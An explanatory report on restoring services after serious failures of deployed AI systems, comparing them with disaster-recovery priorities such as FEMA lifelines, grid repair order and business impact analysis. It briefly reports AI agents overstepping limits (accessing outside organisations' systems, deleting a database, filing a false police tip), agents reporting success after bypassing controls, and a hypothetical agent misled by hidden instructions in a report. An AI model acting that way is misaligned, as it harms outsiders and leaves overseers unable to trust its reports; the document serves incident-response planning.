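# Incident response and service restoration priorities after serious failures of deployed AI systems

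## What counts as a serious failure and who has to respond

Incident response is the organised work of limiting and repairing damage when a computer system breaks down or comes under attack. When the system is an AI model in daily use, at least two organisations share that work. The developer trains the model and usually serves it to others. The operator, such as a hospital, bank or transport company, uses the model in its own service. They have to decide together what to switch off and what to restore first, often before anyone knows what went wrong.

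In August 2025 some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate bugs in the systems that serve the models. From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how traffic is spread across servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic deployed a fix for the first bug on 4 September, a month after it appeared. Claude kept answering throughout, and the company's own evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting.

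A serious failure is a failure of an AI system in use that causes, or could soon cause, injury, loss of an essential service, or large financial or legal harm. The August bugs were a nuisance for most people, but they could have been serious for a firm that passed the answers straight to patients or into payments. Microsoft makes the same point in a security blog post on AI incident response, comparing a model that gets medical facts wrong with one that gets trivia wrong. The developer usually can't tell which kind of case it is dealing with, so the operator has to make much of the judgement.

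Older definitions fit less well. NIST, the US standards institute, in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), uses a legal definition that turns on someone jeopardising information or systems "without lawful authority", or on a breach of law or policy. Engineers who misroute their own company's traffic hardly come under that. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), goes by behaviour instead: an AI incident is a case where a system departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards, beyond what society or the organisation will tolerate. That catches the bugs, but it leaves the threshold to each organisation's tolerance. (Statutes have definitions of their own, with reporting deadlines attached.)

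### Four kinds of failure

Slides by NIST sort AI incidents by origin, into misuse and malfunction. People trying to get a service back often don't know the origin yet, so it helps to sort by what they can observe:

1. The service is down.
2. The service runs, but its answers have become wrong.
3. The system produces harmful content or takes harmful actions.
4. The system acts outside its operators' instructions.

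Outages are the familiar kind of serious failure. On 13 November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged at 9:58 UTC that users were having trouble logging in to Claude, and it declared the problem resolved two hours later. At 13:09 it acknowledged a second disruption, which also affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. The second disruption lasted until 15:38, according to the Hindustan Times article *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. Outages are easy to notice, and the obvious remedy is to switch to another supplier, but other suppliers may be down too. On 3 September 2026 three rival services were out at the same time, as Schoon reported in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (2026).

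Wrong answers from a running service are harder to catch. In April 2026 Anthropic published a second account of this sort, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It describes three product changes that made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, worse without affecting the API or the servers running the model. One change was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the tool kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Human and automated code review, several layers of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug, and engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

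Microsoft points out that a gap in a safety classifier, the filter that screens a model's outputs, can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. A system's actions can also do harm, even when it is doing roughly what someone asked. In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, as the Associated Press recounts in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The tip went to spam and never reached an officer.

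In the fourth kind of failure, an AI system does something it had no permission to do. In October 2026 CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, issued an advisory about AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. During developers' research and evaluation runs, agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks, reached live systems of Indian organisations and accessed business records. According to The Indian Express, in *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, none of those organisations had noticed; the developers found every case in their own reviews. Strictly speaking, these were experiments rather than deployed services. The developer was also the operator, and the harm fell on outsiders.

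The third and fourth kinds can be hard to tell apart. If an agent deletes a customer's files, whether that is the third or fourth kind depends on what the agent's instructions allowed, and a responder may need a while to find out.

An uptime monitor can miss every failure on this list except the outage. It sends a small request at regular intervals and records whether a reply comes back, how fast, and with what error code. It doesn't check whether the reply is correct, so a wrong drug dose returned in half a second counts as a success. An agent that logs in with a password it came across looks much like any other user logging in, and the agent's own report may not reveal the problem. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber says that an agent that has deleted data or bypassed a control will sometimes report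 that the task went fine.

The useful signals of a failure are odd patterns in the outputs, a jump in user complaints, or a change in behaviour after an update. Microsoft says many organisations don't yet collect these signals and may first hear of a failure from customers or social media. But complaints are an unreliable warning. In August 2025, Anthropic at first couldn't tell complaints about a real fault from the usual ones, and its privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could open to check.

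### Who holds which levers

The developer controls the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the filters around it, and who can access it. In an emergency, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the developer can retrain the model, revoke access, restrict what agents can do, or return to an earlier version known to be safe. Returning to an earlier version is called a rollback, as is returning to an earlier prompt or configuration.

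An operator that rents its model can't change the weights, but it can switch off the application that delivers the outputs, and it knows whether a pharmacist reads each suggestion first or a pump acts on it directly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists other things responders have to deal with besides the model itself, including prompts, the sources the model retrieves from, the tools it may use and its authority to make decisions. The operator usually controls many of these. An operator that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines has nearly all the controls, though it may lack the staff to use some of them.

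When control is split like this, each party can plausibly blame another. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, says that the model provider typically blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its tenant, and the application team blames the model. Japan's AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical case in which a planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and ships goods from a warehouse in the middle of the night. The developer says the model is normal, the firm that supplied the agent says the command was unexpected, and the warehouse's owner has no logs and no identified cause.

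A contract can settle some of this beforehand. NIST advises organisations to write down how they and their providers divide responsibilities, including who may act on whose behalf. It also notes that, within the operator, leadership may have to decide whether to shut down a critical service, while the owners of business processes often know best what to restore first. If only one person is authorised to switch off the model, the operator can't do so while that person is unavailable.

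Others may also respond, but someone at the developer or the operator still has to change or disconnect the model. Regulators can investigate. The Citizen reported in *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies by autumn 2026. A body like CERT-In can warn organisations that don't know they have been affected. Ambulance crews and police deal with injuries and dangers, whatever caused them.

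### The phases of response, and where AI strains them

Security teams commonly work through six phases, which *AI incident response plans*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, applies to AI. To prepare, an organisation lists its AI systems and records how each normally behaves. It then detects that something is wrong and confirms it. The third phase is containment, which means any measure that stops or limits continuing harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause. In the IAPP guide, containment starts with addressing the immediate damage, followed by pausing the system and bringing in temporary alternatives. The team then removes the cause, recovers by returning a tested system to use, and reviews what happened. Playbooks such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) give more detail. NIST used to describe incident response as a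 cycle of four broader phases, but its 2025 revision replaced them with six functions. Govern, identify and protect are standing preparation, while detect, respond and recover make up the response itself. Lessons now feed back at any point instead of only at the end.

In this sequence, engineers remove the cause before recovery begins. That works fairly well when they can find the cause in a day, but with AI systems they often can't.

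One reason is that a language model's output is partly random. The model computes a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a good answer now and a bad one a minute later. Faults in the systems that serve the model can also be intermittent. One of the 2025 bugs appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

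Tests can easily miss such a fault. If it affects each request independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* test requests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. In early August 2025 the rate was 0.8%, so a hundred tests would all miss the fault about 45% of the time, and an engineer would need 373 for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Detection was probably harder in practice, because a user who had landed on a wrong server tended to stay there. Failures therefore clustered, and repeated tests from one session added little information. Claude also often recovered from an isolated slip, so a test that hit the fault might not have revealed it.

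Another reason is that the fault may not be in any one line of code. Sometimes investigators narrow down the contributing factors but never isolate a defect. Microsoft describes the root cause of an AI failure as a probability distribution, shaped by training data, context and whatever users type, which fits these cases but not all failures. Anthropic's engineers eventually found a routing error, a bad configuration and a compiler bug in 2025, and in 2026 one of the causes was a plain English instruction telling the model to keep its answers short. These were slow to find because several overlapped, each affecting different users at different times, so together they looked like random decline.

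When responders can't see which part of a system is at fault, they tend to shut down too much, and Japan's AI Safety Institute treats this as one of the main dangers. It attributes the problem partly to AI updating itself during operation, but that only loosely describes most language models now in use. Their weights stay fixed between releases. The day-to-day changes happen around the model, in retrieved documents, stored memory, connected tools, and the developer's own updates.

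Some serious failures are actions that nobody can undo. In April 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett) reported that Cursor, an AI coding tool, had deleted a company's database in nine seconds. No human reviewer works that fast, and rolling back the model wouldn't have restored the records because a rollback only changes what the agent does next.

### Restoration and reconnection

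After a serious AI failure, unlike an ordinary outage, "it's back" can mean two different things. Restoration is bringing back the function people depend on, by whatever means. Reconnection is putting the AI system that failed back into use. The fallback is whatever provides the function in the meantime, which may be staff, simpler software, an older model or another supplier.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag dangerous drug combinations, and at 10:00 a pharmacist sees that it has missed an obvious one. By 10:15 the hospital has turned the model off. By 11:00 two extra pharmacists and an old rule-based checker are screening every prescription. This restores the check, at some cost in overtime. The model may stay off for three weeks while the developer looks for the cause, but the hospital doesn't have to risk restarting it early to keep patients safe.

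Three weeks is a plausible figure. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns in its guidebook slides that understanding an AI failure can take weeks. It wants every AI system to have, before deployment, a short-term containment plan for what to do with the system while the failure is being investigated. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), written for regulated firms, proposes a register of AI dependencies arranged by important business service, and an assessment of what could replace each provider. A firm can use such a register to look up what has stopped working for its customers, which it can't do with a plain inventory of models.

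A company can also reconnect an AI system before it restores service. After the nine-second deletion, the company could in principle have had its coding agent running again within minutes, with the database still gone.

Restoration is mostly the operator's responsibility, but reconnection takes both parties. The developer has to show that the fault is gone, and the operator has to decide whether that is good enough for its own use. The developer's all-clear may not cover every route by which customers reach the model. *Model output quality* (2025), on Anthropic's status page, lists the 2025 incident as resolved on 17 September. Anthropic's postmortem gives 18 September as the date by which the routing fix would have reached Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which other companies use Claude. A Bedrock operator that relied on the status page could have reconnected a day early, though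 the share of requests misrouted on Bedrock never exceeded 0.18%.

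## How disaster research ranks life safety, utilities and commerce

The hospital in the last example restored its drug checks within an hour and left the model off for three weeks. Emergency managers make similar choices for whole towns after storms and earthquakes. Their order is usually summed up as life safety, then utilities, then commerce, though no single authority states it in quite those words. It combines a rule for crews at the scene, a US government scheme for essential services and a 1977 model of how cities recover. Putting life safety first is much better justified than putting commerce last.

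### The rule for crews at the scene

US responders work to three priorities, which are life safety, incident stabilisation and property preservation, according to *Overall Priorities*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Stabilising an incident means stopping it from getting worse, for example by keeping a fire from reaching the next building.

FEMA warns that these priorities are "not a set of steps". Crews often work on all of them at once, and one action can serve several. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Pre-incident planning at facilities aids first responders in emergency* points out that putting out a fire is often the main way to save the people inside a burning building. The ranking matters only when a crew can't do everything. If one ladder can reach either a person at a window or a burning roof, the crew uses it to reach the person.

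The same is largely true of an AI model that is giving nurses wrong doses. Switching it off both protects patients and stops the incident from growing. Responders only have to choose between priorities afterwards, when the same few engineers could either set up a substitute for the dose check or save the billing records.

Most fire departments use these three priorities, but some chiefs think there should be a fourth. In the International Association of Fire Chiefs' *Understanding the 4th Incident Priority & How Departments Can Add it* (2026), Mark Burdick asks how crews can help a householder get through the aftermath of a fire.

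### What counts as a lifeline

The rule for crews doesn't help much across a whole region, where thousands of things are broken and most of them threaten somebody indirectly. In 2017 FEMA had to divide its resources among three major hurricanes and the California wildfires, and it responded by grouping the most important services into lifelines. FEMA's *Community Lifelines* page defines a lifeline as a service that keeps critical government and business functions running and is essential to health and safety or economic security.

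FEMA originally defined seven lifelines. On 1 August 2023, it moved water out of the food and shelter lifeline and into its own, according to EPA's *FEMA's Community Lifelines Construct*. The table draws on FEMA's *Community Lifelines Implementation Toolkit* (2023), which includes example targets for each lifeline.

| Lifeline | Some of what it covers | Example of a target for "stabilised" |
|---|---|---|
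| Safety and Security | Police, fire service, search and rescue | Enough rescue teams are on the scene to help all survivors |
| Food, Hydration, Shelter | Commercial food supply, bottled water, housing | Everyone has food and temporary drinking water |
| Health and Medical | Hospitals, dialysis, pharmacies | Everyone can get the care they require |
| Energy | Power grid, fuel, petrol stations | Generators run the critical sites, and people can get fuel |
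| Communications | Phone networks, data centres, emergency calls, banking, card payments | People can reach emergency services and financial services |
| Transportation | Roads, buses, rail, aviation, ports | Routes are open by normal or alternate means |
| Hazardous Materials | Chemical and nuclear sites, spills | Responders have found and secured all contaminated areas |
| Water Systems | Drinking water, wastewater | Everyone has basic water and wastewater services, temporary or permanent |

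FEMA lists the lifelines in the order its staff report on them, so energy isn't ranked above transport. Priority goes to whichever lifelines the disaster has destabilised. AI has no lifeline of its own. A model that helps send out ambulances would presumably count under emergency dispatch, and one that summarises sales calls wouldn't count at all. This framework is useful to an operator, who can start with the service people need and consider the software afterwards.

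For each component of a lifeline, staff record what has disrupted it, whom that affects, what responders are doing, what is delaying them, and when they expect a change. In FEMA's example, debris on the roads has stopped the buses and left 100,000 people without public transport. Crews are clearing the routes to critical facilities first, smaller vehicles run where buses can't, and full service is about a week away. The source of delay can be another component of the same lifeline, as the roads are here, or a different lifeline.

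Each component also gets a colour. Grey means nobody yet knows how bad the disruption is, red means a severe disruption that needs immediate attention, yellow means a partial or temporarily patched service, and green means a service back at its pre-disaster level. Including grey is sensible because a service that nobody has checked otherwise tends to look like one that works.

### Why a generator can count

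FEMA considers a lifeline stabilised when people are getting the basic service, even if the damage hasn't been repaired. The service can come from a temporary substitute, such as a tent used as a hospital or a generator used in place of the grid. FEMA's *Incident Stabilization Guide* (2019), an operational draft, describes a case in which four of a county's ten dialysis centres have closed. The other six have room for the two hundred patients who need treatment elsewhere, and responders arrange transport for those who need it. Repairs could take two weeks to six months, but the service is already stable because every patient is getting dialysis.

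The difference between restoration and reconnection also applies to buildings. Patients can't wait six months for plumbing repairs, so emergency managers have to measure success by whether patients get treated. But the six open centres now handle the patient load of ten, and another failure would be worse than the first. FEMA therefore says that stabilised services need continuous monitoring and remain vulnerable until permanent solutions are in place.

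FEMA's 2019 guide would have marked the dialysis service green, but its 2023 toolkit uses yellow for a service running on temporary means. Yellow seems better for an AI operator too. If two extra pharmacists are doing the work of a failed model, patients may be safe, but managers who saw green would think they could send the pharmacists home. The boundary between a stopgap and a repair is not sharp, though. FEMA's *Course Introduction*, which still teaches seven lifelines, treats running portable generators as a temporary response, but installing generators at a critical site can count as re-establishing the service.

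Temporary measures usually come first because they're quick. When a winter storm cut power to hundreds of thousands of people in early 2026, FEMA said it would send 90 generators, 485,000 meals and 770,000 litres of water to staging sites, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *States Reeling from Winter Storm Encounter a Smaller FEMA*. Meanwhile, state and local governments worked on the power and roads.

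Lifesaving and life-sustaining work also comes first when money is short. In April 2026, FEMA's disaster fund fell below $3 billion during a lapse in the agency's funding. FEMA (2026) kept paying for this work, and for survivors' critical needs and housing, but delayed non-urgent recovery, including permanent repairs to public buildings and utilities. It therefore put emergency power ahead of rebuilding the power system, even though both come under "utilities".

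### The 1977 sequence and its critics

The idea that recovery has an order goes back largely to *Reconstruction Following Disaster* (1977), by Haas, Kates and Bowden. They studied San Francisco after the 1906 earthquake, Anchorage and Managua after later earthquakes, and Rapid City, South Dakota, after a flood. They concluded that the sequence is "ordered, knowable, and predictable", as quoted in *The Disaster Cycle*, a teaching page from California State University, Long Beach.

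They divided the sequence into four periods:

1. In the emergency period, people search for survivors, treat the injured, shut off broken gas lines and set up temporary housing.
2. In the restoration period, they patch up whatever they can repair, including utilities, homes and businesses.
3. In the first reconstruction period, they replace what was destroyed.
4. In the second, they build memorials and improvements, and the city develops further.

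Each period was supposed to last roughly ten times as long as the one before. A city that needed two weeks for the emergency would need about 20 weeks for restoration and 200 weeks, or nearly four years, for replacement. Four cities are weak evidence for such a rule, and much of the later criticism was about the tenfold steps.

The sequence in Haas and his colleagues' 1977 model supports putting rescue before repair. It gives much less support to putting utilities before commerce, because people patch up both in the same period. Citing the model for the full three-step ranking overstates what it shows.

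Later researchers doubted that the periods are separate. Neal (1997), in *Reconsidering the phases of disaster*, reviewed earlier divisions of disasters into phases and found numerous problems with treating the phases as distinct. Tierney and Oliver-Smith (2012), in *Social Dimensions of Disaster Recovery*, argue that stages overlap, that recovery can stall or go backwards, and that different groups in the same area reach the same milestone at different times. After Hurricane Katrina, some families moved through a series of temporary homes into housing they thought was permanent, then had to leave that too.

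Tierney and Oliver-Smith also think a uniform model does harm when officials plan from it. If officials declare that a whole region is in the restoration stage, they may withdraw emergency help from a district that still needs it. *Stop going around in circles* (2021) reports similar complaints about the popular "disaster cycle" diagram, in which one disaster leads through a set of phases to the next.

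FEMA's planning already reflects much of this criticism. Its *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) covers response and recovery together and assumes that lifelines will stabilise at different times. The criticism concerns the timing of the phases and leaves the ranking mostly intact. A manager can still send the only spare generator to the dialysis centre before the office block, even if other districts are already rebuilding, but she can't make every district wait until the whole region has finished one phase before starting the next. An operator with several services on one failed model is in the same position. Hospital wards may still be using paper records when the appointment desk is ready to test the model again.

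### How utilities choose what to repair

Electricity companies have the most practice at deciding what to restore first. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of US investor-owned utilities, describes the usual order in *Understanding the Electric Power Industry's Response and Restoration Process*. Crews first make fallen live wires safe and assess the damage. They then repair power plants, followed by high-voltage transmission lines and the substations that feed local networks. Critical sites such as hospitals, police stations and water works come next. After that, crews go wherever one repair will reconnect the most customers, and finish with lines that serve one or a few houses.

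The early steps restore the company's own equipment because power has to pass through it to reach customers. Repairing a hospital's local cable doesn't help if the substation behind it is dead. Most power plants also need some electricity to start, so after a total collapse, as in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, operators have to begin with plants that can start unaided, often hydroelectric ones, or borrow power from a neighbouring grid. The order therefore gives priority both to what other things need, such as a substation, and to what people would die without, such as a hospital. The hospital can use a generator until its turn comes.

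Telephone and data companies follow a more formal scheme, the US Telecommunications Service Priority programme, which requires them to repair enrolled lines before ordinary ones. Each enrolled line has one of five priority levels. The Federal Communications Commission's rules put national security leadership first, followed by military readiness and attack warning, then public health, safety and law and order, and finally public welfare and the national economy.

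Commerce ranks near the bottom in this programme, as the general ranking would suggest, but life safety isn't at the top. The programme grew out of Cold War planning, and its order reflects what its designers feared. An organisation normally has to apply for priority before anything goes wrong, so a clinic that never enrolled its line waits with everybody else, however urgent its calls. An AI developer with thousands of business customers would have the same difficulty if it tried to reconnect the most important ones first, because it generally doesn't know which of them run emergency rooms.

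### How many people an outage kills

The general ranking puts utilities below life safety, but studies of deaths during blackouts suggest that outages can themselves endanger lives.

On 14 August 2003 a power failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and New York City was without full power until the following night. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in the city from accidents and disease. They used daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 to model how many to expect on the blackout days, allowing for weather, season and long-term trends. Deaths from accidents were 122% above the expected level (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%), and deaths from disease were 25% above it (12% to 41%).

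The accident estimate is very imprecise, since a city has few accidental deaths in a day and there was only one blackout to study. The disease estimate is firmer and probably matters more. The death rate stayed slightly raised for the rest of August, which suggests that the blackout didn't only hasten the deaths of people who would have died within the week, since the rate should then have dipped. It is harder to tell how far the result applies elsewhere, because New York in August is hot and full of tall buildings, so losing lifts and air conditioning there is worse than in most places.

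Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, caused a much longer outage. The official death toll stayed at 64 for months. Kishore and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households about deaths. They compared the death rate with the official rate for the year before and estimated 4,645 extra deaths by the end of December, with a 95% interval of 793 to 8,498. The interval is wide because only a few dozen deaths had occurred in the surveyed households.

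A team at George Washington University used death registrations instead. *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* (2018) compared registered deaths with the number expected without the hurricane, after adjusting for the many people who had left the island. It estimated 2,975 extra deaths by February 2018, with an interval from 2,658 to 3,290. The Puerto Rican government adopted this figure. It covers a longer period than the household survey but falls well within the survey's range, and both estimates are dozens of times the original count.

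Neither team could say how many of these people died from lack of electricity, because the storm also cut roads, water and telephones. But the households in Kishore's survey went without power for 84 days on average, and about a third of the deaths they reported were attributed to delayed or interrupted medical care. About 14% of households had trouble getting medicines, and nearly 10% had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity.

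A power cut can threaten property at first and lives later, when a battery runs out or a prescription ends. Ranking by sector misses this change because it treats "utilities" as equally urgent in the first hour and the tenth week. Death counts also come too late to guide anyone during the outage, so managers have to work out beforehand who will be in danger and how soon. An operator whose AI service handles repeat prescriptions faces a small version of the same problem. An outage may harm nobody on the first day, but some patients will run out of tablets on the fourth.

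### Texas, February 2021

A seemingly sensible list of critical sites helped make a blackout in Texas worse. The fullest account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid.

A severe cold spell raised demand for heating and froze power stations and gas wells. Early on 15 February, the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, no longer had enough power to meet demand. If demand stays above supply for even a few minutes, generators start disconnecting to avoid damage, and the whole grid can collapse. ERCOT therefore ordered local utilities to cut power to customers, eventually by as much as 20,000 megawatts. It was the largest deliberate power cut in US history. More than 4.5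 million people lost electricity, some for as long as four days.

The utilities tried to spare the circuits that served hospitals and other critical sites. But much of Texas's electricity comes from burning gas, and gas wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors often run on electricity. FERC and NERC staff found that most of the gas production and processing facilities they surveyed had never been identified as critical. So some of the power cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations. Those stations got less gas and produced less electricity, which made the shortage harder to end.

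This loop caused only part of the disaster. Gas production had started falling before the cuts, and the investigators found that freezing weather reduced the gas supply more than loss of power did. Frozen equipment at the power stations was the largest single cause of their outages. A better list of critical sites would have kept some gas flowing, but the wells would still have frozen.

Even so, the loop shows why services shouldn't be ranked only by how directly they protect life. A compressor in an empty field may keep a clinic's lights on, but it looks far less important than the clinic to a utility employee choosing which circuits to switch off. FERC and NERC staff recommended identifying gas facilities and protecting them from such cuts, and Texas passed a law that year to bring critical ones into the scheme.

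Adding sites to a protected list also makes the list less useful for deciding whose power to cut. With so many circuits protected and so much demand to shed, utilities struggled to rotate the cuts between neighbourhoods as they had planned. Some homes stayed dark for days, while others kept their power because they shared a circuit with a hospital. The state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from exposure to cold.

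AI operators can fall into the same loop. Suppose an insurer shuts down every tool that shares a supplier with its failed claims model, including the login system its staff need to process claims by hand. The login system protects no one directly and would score low on most priority lists, but switching it off would remove the manual fallback.

### The people at the end of the line

Restoring service to the most customers first leaves those at the end of long rural lines waiting longest. Critics object that the same people tend to wait each time, and that they are often poor.

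There is decent evidence that rural and poor communities wait longer for power after hurricanes. Román and colleagues (2019), in *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, used nightly satellite images to see when the lights came back in each settlement. Power failures of more than 120 days affected 41% of rural municipalities and 29% of urban ones. Within cities, poor residents often waited longest. On the mainland, Ganz, Duan and Ji (2023), in *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages*, studied eight hurricanes that had cut off more than 15 million customers. When they divided counties into tenths by socioeconomic status, each step down was associated with an outage about 6% longer, or nearly three hours on average.

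Utilities reply that they set the repair order by the wiring and the number of customers, not by income, and that a different order would leave more people without power for longer. For example, a crew might be able to fix a main line serving 3,000 homes in two hours or a remote line serving 40 homes in six. If it starts with the main line, the 3,000 homes wait two hours and the 40 wait eight, a total of 6,320 home-hours without power. If it starts with the remote line, the total is 24,240.

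The Puerto Rican data partly support the utilities' explanation. Román and his colleagues found that differences within cities mainly followed housing density, and that many poor residents lived in detached houses, where each repair reconnected fewer people. The poor may have come last without anyone intending it, but that does not make the pattern harmless. The George Washington University team found that the risk of death stayed elevated longest in the poorest municipalities. This fits Tierney and Oliver-Smith's account, in which inequality shapes both how people recover and how well.

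Counting home-hours also gives each one equal weight. Suppose that one of the 40 remote homes belongs to a man on an oxygen machine with a four-hour battery. His power returns after eight hours if the crew starts with the main line and after six if it starts with his own, so the battery runs out either way. He needs an oxygen cylinder or a generator, and a van can bring either while the crew works on the main line. FEMA asks emergency managers to look out for people who rely on powered medical equipment and may need help sooner than others.

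This answers much of the objection. If someone can deliver a substitute to the few people in danger, the crew can repair the grid in the most efficient order without leaving them to die. But this requires knowing who those people are, and it doesn't help a village that is cold and miserable for three weeks but not in danger. Treating that village fairly still requires slower repairs elsewhere or sturdier lines built before the storm. A developer that reconnects its largest accounts first would owe its smaller customers a similar answer, especially if one of them is a rural clinic.

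### Whether commerce belongs last

"Commerce" includes essential businesses such as pharmacies as well as inessential ones such as jewellers. FEMA's lifelines already cover many ordinary commercial services, including food distribution, pharmacies, petrol stations, banking and card payments. People in a disaster get most of their food from shops if the shops can open, and relief convoys can't replace a whole city's supermarkets for long.

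After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the US Energy Information Administration estimated that about two-thirds of petrol stations in the metropolitan area had no petrol for sale on 2 November. Some lacked fuel and others lacked the electricity to pump it. Backup generators need fuel, so when petrol stations close, hospitals and households that rely on generators can lose power again. A card-payment failure can likewise keep people from buying food that shops have in stock, particularly if cash machines are down too.

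The danger is that every business can make this argument. A shopping centre sells food, so its owners might claim a repair crew ahead of a housing estate. FEMA's targets suggest a way to limit such claims, because they require enough of a service rather than full restoration. Survivors must have food and access to financial services, which may take a few supermarkets and some working cash machines. Other lifelines that are still short of their targets can then take priority over the remaining shops.

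The same test can give a single company's systems different priorities. A supermarket chain might use one AI model to reorder stock, approve card payments and recommend wine. If losing the model stops approvals and leaves customers with no way to buy food, approvals belong near the top of the list. Reordering can wait until the shelves begin to empty, perhaps two days, and wine recommendations can wait indefinitely.

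## Working out a restoration order for services that depend on AI

An operator with thirty uses of an AI model has to work out most of the restoration order before an incident. A supermarket chain with three uses can rank them by common sense, but thirty are too many to rank that way while half of them are broken. To set the order, the operator lists the functions that use the model, estimates how much harm each failure would do and how long each repair would take, records what each function depends on, and decides how long each may be down.

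### Business impact analysis

Continuity planners call most of this work business impact analysis. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), usually cited as SP 800-34, describes NIST's version for US federal agencies. The planner first asks which business processes a computer system supports and what would happen if each one stopped. She then lists what each process needs to run again, such as staff, data and software. Finally, she ranks the parts of the system, so a server's priority depends on the work people do with it.

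The analysis sets two time limits. The maximum tolerable downtime is the longest interruption to a process that its owners will accept. The recovery time objective is the longest time an organisation allows a function to be down. It normally has to be shorter, because staff need time after recovery to work through the backlog. In NIST's invented example, invoicing can stop for 72 hours and replies to enquiries for 36. The most essential federal functions may be down for at most 12 hours.

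NIST suggests choosing the recovery time by cost. Fast recovery needs expensive standby systems, while slow recovery prolongs the disruption, so NIST recommends the point where the two cost curves cross. The cheapest choice is the recovery time with the lowest total cost, which may not be where the curves cross. The choice also depends on whose harms the planner counts. The harms in NIST's example are idle staff, complaints and bad press, which all fall on the organisation or its reputation, so an ambulance service that counted only those would leave out harm to its patients.

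ISO's *Security and resilience* (2021), a guideline that supports the business continuity standard ISO 22301, describes similar steps, but top management ranks the products and services before anyone ranks the activities that deliver them. That order seems better for AI, because an engineer can estimate how long a repair will take but shouldn't have to decide alone whether hospital alerts matter more than card payments.

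Both guides predate the wide use of language models and mostly cover systems that stop working. A model can also keep running and be wrong, so the operator needs to estimate, for each function, both the harm from losing it and the harm from relying on it while it is faulty. If the second is greater, switching the function off reduces harm even before a substitute is ready.

Planners also need to think more carefully about backups. NIST has them set a recovery point objective, the point in time to which they must be able to recover their data. Suppose a faulty agent has been writing wrong entries into patient records for three days. Last night's backup also contains those entries, so the hospital needs a copy from before the fault began and some way to recover the genuine entries made during those three days.

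### Estimating harm and repair time

A function's harm rate is the estimated harm per hour while it is missing or faulty. Suppose a hospital's model screens 200 prescriptions an hour, and one in 500 contains a dangerous error that the model would catch. Without the model, pharmacists catch three-quarters of those errors, so the hospital lets through 0.1 dangerous prescriptions an hour, or one every ten hours. The share that pharmacists catch is probably the hardest of these numbers to guess, but the hospital can measure it by having them screen a batch of old prescriptions without the model.

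Harm rates also change over time, as when the patients run out of tablets on the fourth day. *Scheduling Post-Disaster Repairs in Electricity Distribution Networks* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2017) says that the costs of a power cut rise exponentially as it goes on, but its model gives each location a constant rate. Constant rates are a common simplification because they make the mathematics much easier. An operator can use them for the first day, then re-estimate them and re-sort the services that are still down.

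Repair time here means the time until people have the function back by the quickest acceptable means, even though the developer may take weeks to find the fault. If rolling back the shared model fixes every function at once, responders don't need a restoration order. The order matters when engineers have to work on one function at a time, such as when they move each to a substitute model, rewrite its prompts and test the results.

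### Mapping dependencies

A dependency is a service or component that must work before another can. To map dependencies, the operator lists what each function needs, then what those things need, and so on. For example, a model that helps send out ambulances needs the developer's API, a network connection and current map data, and the dispatchers have to be able to log in.

Login is easy to overlook, as in the insurer's case, and it can fail at the same time as the model. OpenAI's *Increased errors for ChatGPT, Sora, and API* (2025), a notice about a full outage that February, lists login, conversations, search and file uploads among the affected components.

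Operators can't see some of their dependencies. In another OpenAI outage, BTW Media counted 18 affected components and reported that OpenAI was working on a remedy with an unnamed "downstream infrastructure provider". A customer couldn't have put that provider on its dependency map or checked whether its backup supplier used the same one. Operators can ask suppliers which providers they use when they sign the contract, though a supplier may refuse to answer or change providers later.

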